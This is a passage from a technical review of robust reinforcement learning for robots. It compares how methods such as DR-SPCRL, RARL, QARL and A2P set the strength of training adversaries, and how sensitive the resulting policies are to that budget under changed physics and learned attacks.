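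The method's formula contains no return, although Liu and colleagues say that the method responds to relative performance, and Schott and colleagues describe it as strengthening attacks when the protagonist does well. The size of the difference between two motor commands doesn't reliably indicate a difference in performance, since very different commands may be equally good and a small difference may decide whether the robot falls.

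The direction of the adjustment is also unclear. Liu and colleagues write that the attack should weaken when the adversary's action is close to the protagonist's, but in the formula a below-average distance makes the sign positive and increases the adversary's share. Anyone reproducing the method would need to check which version the released code uses.

### What the designer still has to choose

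These methods are attractive mainly because they seem to remove the need to choose a budget. Liu and colleagues note that finding a good fixed strength takes several training runs per task, while A2P needs only one. The table lists the choices that remain.

| Method | What adjusts the strength | Limit that the designer sets | Other choices that affect the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR-SPCRL | marginal loss of worst-case return | target radius | starting radius, pacing parameter, step size |
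| LiRA | loss of predictability | maximum disturbance | tolerance, level of weak noise, penalty for departing from it, speed of adjustment |
| Reward-preserving attacks | return still within reach | radius and extended radius | fraction to preserve, spread of magnitudes, speed of the reference policy |
| RRL-Stack | returns of protagonist and oracle | range of environments | weight $w$, or how smoothly it adjusts |
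| REFORMA | nothing in training; the drone infers its conditions in flight | range of strengths | design of the encoder and adaptation module |
| A2P | distance between actions | none below full control | starting share, step size, weight of past distances |

Five of the six methods still need a limit on the disturbance, and some of the limits are generous. DR-SPCRL's target radius of 1 would allow a 10% chance of slipping to rise to about 69% at every step. Satheesh and colleagues justify this radius on the grounds that it covers a wide range of changes, but do not compare it with the errors of any real machine. A2P, the sixth method, has neither a limit nor a target. Its final strength depends on how the two players' actions happened to differ during training, and nothing connects that strength to the conditions the robot will meet.

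The new settings can still be easier to choose than a force. Kobayashi took two measurements to find a range for his tolerance, one without disturbance and one with the adversary at full strength. He then searched within this range on one version of the worm and used the result on the others. The fraction of the return to preserve has no units, so a designer can understand it without knowing the robot's weight, but Schott and colleagues chose this fraction and both radii by grid search, which takes many training runs.

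Deciding how much performance to give up is also different from deciding which disturbances are plausible. Suppose a delivery robot will meet shoves of up to 100 N. A method that stops strengthening the adversary at 60 N, because further robustness would reduce performance too much, leaves the robot unprepared for the hardest shoves. If the robot will never meet more than 20 N, the same method makes it robust to forces it doesn't need to withstand. The returns during training are identical in both cases, so the designer can't use them to determine which case applies.

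A designer can use both kinds of information, taking the limit from measurements of real disturbances and using the loss in nominal performance from robustness to decide how quickly to approach it. If the method settles below the limit, as DR-SPCRL does, the designer can add a final stage of training at the limit and then check how much nominal performance drops.

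## How much the final policy depends on the budget

A designer who measures disturbances carefully can still set the target budget too high or too low by a factor of two. This error hardly matters if policies trained at 50 N and 100 N behave much alike, but it could make the robot fall if each policy copes only with forces close to those it trained on. To find out which is the case, the designer has to train policies at several budgets and test each one under several conditions.

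### Training budgets and test conditions

A full test of sensitivity has four steps:

1. Choose a range of training budgets, including zero, and train several policies at each one from different random starting points. Keep the training time and all other settings the same.
2. Freeze the policies and measure their nominal performance.
3. Measure their returns again with changed physics, such as different masses and friction.
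4. Train a fresh adversary against each frozen policy at each of several test budgets, and record the returns.

The results form a table with a row for each training budget and a column for each test. A row shows how one policy's return falls as conditions get harder. A column shows how much the choice of training budget matters under one set of conditions. If $R_{ij}$ is the return in test $j$ of a policy trained at budget $i$, the regret for choosing that budget is

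$$\max_k R_{kj}-R_{ij},$$

the gap between this policy and the best one in the same test.

Such a table can be computed exactly for the linear system $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t$ with a penalty on each push. The entries below are total costs from a start at $x=1$, so lower is better. The test adversary uses a fixed energy $\sum_t w_t^2$ in the most damaging way.

| Training | No adversary | Energy 0.1 | Energy 1/3 | Error grows 50% per step | Controls 80% too strong |
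|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 1.62 | 2.28 | 3.25 | 6.22 | 1.40 |
| Price 3 | 1.73 | 2.12 | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.18 |
| Price 2 (strongest) | 2.00 | 2.20 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 5.56 |

In each of the first three columns, the best policy is the one whose training adversary was closest in strength to the test adversary. The policy trained at a price of 3 is the safest choice for a designer who doesn't know which of these three tests resembles real use. Its largest regret is 0.11, compared with 0.38 for the policy trained against the strongest adversary and 0.59 for the one trained without an adversary.

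The last two columns show tests with changed physics and no adversary. When the error grows by itself, the policy trained against the strongest adversary has less than half the cost of the policy trained without one. When the controls are stronger than expected, it has four times the cost. Its corrections are meant to remove the whole error at each step, but the stronger controls make them remove 180% of it, so the policy overshoots. A designer who tested only one of these changes would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

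The same thing happens on simulated robots. In the Hopper experiments by Vinitsky and colleagues, training against a single adversary lowered the average return by 7% on one set of changed masses and frictions and almost doubled it on another.

### Searching for the worst attack

The training adversary is a poor test of the finished policy, because the protagonist has spent its whole training adapting to that adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues found that new adversaries could easily exploit policies trained against a single adversary, so they trained the protagonist against a population of adversaries, drawing one at random each time. Testing with a newly trained adversary avoids this problem, but a fragile policy will look robust if the new adversary learns badly.

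In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) measured how serious this problem is for adversaries that falsify a policy's observations. The budget limits the change to each observed number. They trained policies with six robust training methods and attacked each policy with 2,328 learned adversaries, which came from three attack methods, each run with many combinations of training settings. Earlier studies had typically used between 30 and 200 adversaries.

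For one attack method, they tried 432 combinations of settings against each of the six defences and selected the strongest 5%, about 22 combinations. They compared these selections using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of different items in both. For example, two lists of 22 that share five combinations have a similarity of 5/39, or 0.13. The measured similarities were low, so the settings that defeat one policy are often ineffective against another. Tuning an adversary against one policy and reusing it on the others would therefore make the others look more robust than they are.

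Averages over adversaries can also mislead. Andam and colleagues ranked five policies by their returns against the 432 adversaries. A policy that failed catastrophically against some adversaries ranked first by both mean and median return, ahead of one that had no such failures. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the minimum return and the conditional value at risk, here the average return against the worst few per cent of adversaries. The ranking can still depend on what percentage is used. On Walker2d, their own method did better than a competing one, SA-Reg, when they counted only the worst 2% of adversaries or fewer, but worse when they counted more.

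Published scores for WocaR-PPO, which trains without a learned adversary, differ widely at the same nominal budget. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested it on Hopper with a limit of 0.075 on each observation and reported a return of 3,616 without an attack and 2,390 under the most damaging of four attacks. Andam and colleagues reported 3,317 and 596 at the same limit. On HalfCheetah, with a limit of 0.15, the worst returns were 4,269 in the first study and −89 in the second. Andam and colleagues used more adversaries, but that may explain only part of the gap, because they also used their own implementation of the method and a newer version of the simulated tasks.

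Thorough testing takes a lot of computation. Andam and colleagues used about 8,300 processor-hours per task to evaluate six methods at one budget. At that rate, testing a single method at every combination of five training budgets and five test budgets would take about 34,500 processor-hours per task. Random search takes less computation but is less reliable. With 56 randomly chosen combinations of settings, it came close to the strongest attacks from the full search but did not find a stronger one.

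### Fixed, random and rising radii

Satheesh and colleagues compared several ways of setting the radius of an uncertainty set. They trained Hopper policies at a range of fixed radii and tested them with noise and changed physics. Policies trained with small radii performed poorly under these disturbances, while those trained with large radii were over-conservative and got less reward than they could have.

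They then compared seven approaches on four MuJoCo tasks. Five were no robustness budget, a large fixed radius, a radius drawn at random between zero and the target, a linear ramp, and the adaptive rule of DR-SPCRL. The other two were SPACE, which raised the radius only when the worst-case return stopped improving, and ACCEL, which reused and modified radii at which the dual variable was high. Each policy trained for a million steps. In the physics test, they multiplied each physical quantity by a random factor at the start of every episode. For the first five approaches, the table gives the average return over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals, when the factors were within 10% of 1. PPO, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and SAC are standard training algorithms.

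| Radius in training | Hopper, PPO | HalfCheetah, PPO | Hopper, DDPG | Hopper, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,083 ± 122 | 1,468 ± 491 | 675 ± 231 | 1,866 ± 625 |
| Large, fixed | 529 ± 383 | 1,517 ± 706 | 815 ± 170 | 1,782 ± 509 |
| Random | 540 ± 336 | 1,717 ± 773 | 1,217 ± 270 | 1,608 ± 519 |
| Linear ramp | 894 ± 308 | 1,167 ± 39 | 1,067 ± 380 | 1,626 ± 665 |
| Adaptive (DR-SPCRL) | 1,280 ± 188 | 2,339 ± 565 | 993 ± 544 | 2,645 ± 223 |

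With PPO on Hopper, the large fixed radius halved the return relative to ordinary training, and their intervals do not overlap. The order was the same on Walker2d, where ordinary training returned 1,625, the fixed radius 477 ± 91, the ramp 896 ± 115 and the adaptive rule 2,015 ± 277. On HalfCheetah, the fixed radius did 3% better than ordinary training, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty.

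The linear ramp did better than the fixed radius on Hopper and Walker2d, but its average return was below that of ordinary training on all three tasks. The adaptive rule had the highest average return on all three, but its interval overlaps with that of ordinary training on Hopper and HalfCheetah, so five runs are too few to settle the comparison on those two tasks.

The Hopper results also depend on the training algorithm. The same large radius cut the average return by 51% with PPO, raised it by 21% with DDPG and lowered it by 4% with SAC. With DDPG, the random radius did best, and the ramp also beat the adaptive rule. A designer who found a good radius with one algorithm would have to test it again before using it with another.

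The dual formula suggests why a large radius hurt PPO on Hopper but not on HalfCheetah. Because MuJoCo computes a single next state $s'$, the formula for the worst-case future return reduces to

$$V(s')-\beta\varepsilon.$$

The correct $\beta$ is zero, but until the dual network outputs zero, training subtracts a penalty of $\beta\varepsilon$ at every step. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\beta=1.5$, the penalty exceeds Hopper's bonus of 1 for staying up, so a hopper that makes little forward progress would score better by falling and ending the episode. A fall doesn't end an episode on HalfCheetah, so the penalty gives no reason to fall there. A radius that starts small avoids most of the penalty while $\beta$ is still inaccurate. This can't be the whole explanation, since DDPG did better with the large radius than without one.

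If the adaptive rule mainly made policies robust, its lead over ordinary training should grow as the physics changes more. On HalfCheetah, the lead grew from 59% when the physical quantities varied by up to 10% to 143% when they varied by up to 50%. But it shrank from 18% to 14% on Hopper and from 24% to 4% on Walker2d. The adaptive rule may therefore have produced better policies in general, with extra robustness as only part of the benefit. Satheesh and colleagues similarly credit the method with better exploration, and their training curves often show it ahead of ordinary training.

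On the fourth task, Humanoid, the physics test provides little evidence about the budget. PPO's average return without a budget was 133 at 10% variation and 127 at 50%, so a fivefold increase in the disturbance made almost no difference. The adaptive rule had higher returns, 216 ± 99 and 215 ± 113, but they also barely changed.

Satheesh and colleagues also tested the policies with random actions and noisy observations. Across all tests and all three algorithms, the adaptive rule ranked first or second in 154 of 180 comparisons, and they report an average improvement of 24.1% over the second-best method. The rule remained robust when they changed the pacing parameter by a factor of ten. This fits the earlier explanation that the dual variable is close to zero on these deterministic tasks, since the pacing parameter would otherwise change where the radius settles.

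None of the tests used a learned adversary. Random actions and random changes in physics rarely disturb a policy when it is most vulnerable, so a policy could do well in every test and still fail under a few well-timed pushes.

### Policies that specialise in one magnitude

Schott and colleagues ran the experiments that come closest to the full table of training and test budgets. They took a HalfCheetah policy already trained with SAC and trained it under attack for another 30 million steps. The attack moved the policy's observation by a distance $\eta$ in the direction that most reduced the critic's estimate of the return. They trained some policies with a constant $\eta$, some with a random $\eta$ at each attack, and some with the adaptive reward-preserving rule. They did three training runs per setting and tested all the resulting policies over a range of constant $\eta$ values, including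 zero.

Policies trained at a constant magnitude did best when the test magnitude was close to it. Their robustness did not transfer well to much stronger attacks or, less obviously, to much weaker ones. A policy that has adapted to large errors in its observations may rely too little on them even when they are accurate. The linear system shows the same pattern: the policy trained against the strongest adversary had the highest cost when no adversary was present.

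Training with random magnitudes gave policies that coped with a wider range of attacks. It is also a simple way to handle an uncertain budget, because the designer needs only an upper limit. But in the DR-SPCRL results, PPO on Hopper did no better with a random radius than with a large fixed one.

The adaptive rule did better than both alternatives at every magnitude tested. It preserves a fraction $\alpha$ of the return that an attack could destroy. Values of $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.7 gave strong results across the full range of magnitudes, and 0.6 was best. Schott and colleagues had first checked that the rule worked as intended by attacking a fixed policy. As they lowered $\alpha$, the average attack grew stronger and the return fell.

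The results favour the adaptive rule, but they come from one task and three runs. Schott and colleagues also chose the best value of $\alpha$ over the same range of attacks on which they then compared it with the other methods, which tends to overstate how well that value performs. Other ways of choosing the attack's direction gave similar results.

None of these attacks change the robot or its surroundings. A policy can learn to filter out false observations, for instance by relying less on any single sensor, but it can't filter out a push. Policies trained against pushes may therefore not specialise as strongly.

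### Different schedules with the same force cap

Reddi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of learned adversaries that push the robot. They trained policies on 15 simulated tasks, with ten runs per method, then froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it. They also tested the policies without an adversary while varying quantities such as mass and friction. The table gives the change in return relative to SAC without an adversary.

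| Method | Adversary in training | Against a fresh adversary | Changed physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | full force from the start | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | constant share of the protagonist's actions | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT | linear ramp in strength | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force-Curriculum | force rises with the return | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | full force, rationality rises with the return | +4.2% | +48.7% |

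MixedNE-LD is a version of RARL that adds random noise to the networks' updates to help them escape poor solutions.

Four of the five methods produced policies that did worse against a fresh adversary than policies that had never trained against one. Pinto and colleagues had found the opposite for RARL. Reddi and colleagues attribute the poor results to the strong forces, which made it hard for the protagonists to learn the tasks at all. A policy that walks badly earns little return even if it resists pushes well.

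The comparison between RARL and Force-Curriculum is the most useful one for judging whether to raise the force gradually. Both use adversaries that apply external forces to the robot, with the same force caps and the same basic algorithm. RARL applies the full cap from the start, while Force-Curriculum builds up to it. Force-Curriculum did worse on both measures, so on average the gradual increase did not improve the final policy. One possible reason is that its performance gate kept the force low for too long. Each player trained for only 1,000 episodes, and a policy that spent most of them at low force would have had little time to adapt to the full cap. The paper's settings for the force distribution are unclear, which makes the result harder to interpret.

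QARL and RARL also have the same force cap, so the size of the budget can't explain the large gap in robustness between them. Two policies trained under the same cap can differ greatly in robustness, depending on how the adversary's rationality changes during training. Unlike RARL's protagonist, QARL's also receives the adversary's temperature as an input, which may help it adapt.

CAT's results are weaker evidence about ramps than its place in the table suggests, because its adversary alters the protagonist's actions instead of pushing the robot from outside. MixedNE-LD's adversary also works through the protagonist's actions. If the fresh adversary in the final test pushed the robot from outside, CAT and MixedNE-LD were tested on a kind of disturbance absent from their training. If it altered their actions instead, their test was different from the one used for the other methods.

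An average over 15 tasks can also hide large differences between them. On a task where SAC's return is close to zero, a small gain in return is a large percentage gain. RARL and MixedNE-LD did notably badly on the pole task with a sparse reward, and a few such tasks could account for much of a method's average.

### Four times the training force

In the maze task, Reddi and colleagues tested policies against stronger forces than they had trained on. A four-legged robot has to reach a goal by crossing an area where the adversary blows wind from the side. During training, the total force was capped at 600, spread over the robot's body. After training, the researchers multiplied the wind by factors from 0 to 4.

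The QARL policy still reached the goal at four times the training force. It had learned to anchor one leg to the ground and move with the others. Force-Curriculum's policies sometimes succeeded at this level of force, although the method did poorly on average over the 15 tasks. RARL and the remaining methods could not resist these forces. RARL had already settled on a poor policy during training.

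QARL's success proves that the maze is solvable at 600, so RARL failed there because of its training. QARL's success also shows that a policy may withstand forces far above the cap it trained on. Similarly, the ANYmal controller that Shi and colleagues retrained withstood larger orientation errors than its adversary could cause in training.

These examples contrast with the specialised policies of Schott and colleagues, perhaps because the skills are of different types. Bracing a leg against the wind works at many wind speeds, so a policy that learns it at one force can use it at another, but an adjustment for a particular amount of sensor error is useful only near that amount. If that is the reason, a designer can't assume that robustness will carry over to stronger disturbances without testing it on the specific robot.

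### Sweeps of the budget

Neither RARL nor QARL varies the force cap while keeping the rest of the training the same. Both report results at only one cap per task, and a different cap might have changed how the methods ranked.

Some researchers have varied other forms of the budget for learned adversaries. Tessler and colleagues varied the takeover probability, and Zhang, Cao and colleagues varied the penalty per attack. Intermediate values worked best in both cases. In the comparison by Liu, Kuang and Wang, strong perturbations of the motor commands usually protected better than weak ones but lowered nominal performance.

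These results suggest that the budget affects performance and that an intermediate value is often best, but they don't give a general rule for how quickly performance falls on either side of that value. None of these budgets is in newtons, so a designer can't use the results to estimate how much performance would drop from training at 100 N instead of 50 N.

The table lists what each main comparison varied and what it tested.

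| Study | Disturbance in training | What the researchers varied | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddi and colleagues | learned adversary, mostly outside forces | schedule, with one cap per task | fresh adversary, changed physics, stronger wind in the maze |
| Tessler and colleagues | learned adversary, motor commands | share of control | changed mass |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | learned adversaries, motor commands | number of adversaries | changed physics |
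| Satheesh and colleagues | none; a formula gives the worst case | radius and its schedule | random noise, changed physics |
| Schott and colleagues | gradient-based attack on observations | magnitude and its schedule | the same kind of attack at many magnitudes |
| Andam and colleagues | false observations, with or without a learned adversary | training method, with one budget per task in the main comparison | 2,328 learned attacks on observations |

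Only the first three rows concern learned adversaries that disturb the robot itself. The clearest evidence of specialisation comes from attacks on observations, and the clearest evidence that a large fixed budget can ruin training comes from a method with no adversary. Both effects are plausible for forces, and the linear systems show that they can occur, but their size on a walking robot is still unknown.

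### Several policies instead of one budget

If a policy works best near its training budget, a designer can deploy several policies and switch between them. Liu, Deng and colleagues developed a method of this kind, PROTECTED, to defend against attacks on observations. They argue that a policy trained for the worst case is too cautious when attacks are weak, rare or absent.

The method adds policies to a collection one at a time. It trains each new policy together with an adversary, which is trained to find attacks that the new policy handles better than any policy already in the collection. A weak attack can therefore be as useful to the adversary as a strong one if the existing policies are needlessly cautious against it.

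After deployment, the robot picks a policy at random at the start of each episode and gradually favours those that have earned higher returns. With $K$ policies, rewards between 0 and 1 per step and episodes of $H$ steps, the average return over $T$ episodes falls short of the best policy in the collection by at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{T}}.$$

For five policies and 800 episodes, the bound is about 20% of the highest possible return. In practice, the method did better than this and reliably identified the best policy within 800 episodes.

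On Walker2d, the collection of five policies returned 6,319 without an attack and 5,803 under the strongest type of attack, compared with 4,156 and 2,722 for WocaR-PPO. The gains were smaller on HalfCheetah, where the collection returned 7,095 and 4,411, compared with 6,032 and 4,269 for WocaR-PPO, which did slightly better against one of the other learned attacks. Liu, Deng and colleagues also let attacks on the Ant robot switch on and off, and their method earned a higher average return than any single policy they compared it with. Collections of up to three policies were enough to outperform the other methods, although training took about twice as long.

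Such small collections are not always enough. Liu, Deng and colleagues constructed a problem with only two states and two actions in which any collection of fewer than $2^H$ policies, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, falls short of the best possible return by at least 0.25 against some attack. With ten-step episodes, avoiding that shortfall requires at least 1,024 policies.

This method would be risky to use against forces on a real robot. The robot learns which policy suits the conditions by trying the others, and a walking robot that tries an unsuitable policy in a strong wind may fall. Hundreds of trial episodes are easy to run in a simulator but could destroy a real machine. A designer could instead measure the force on the robot as it works, as ADAPT's estimator does, and use the measurement to choose between policies trained at different caps.
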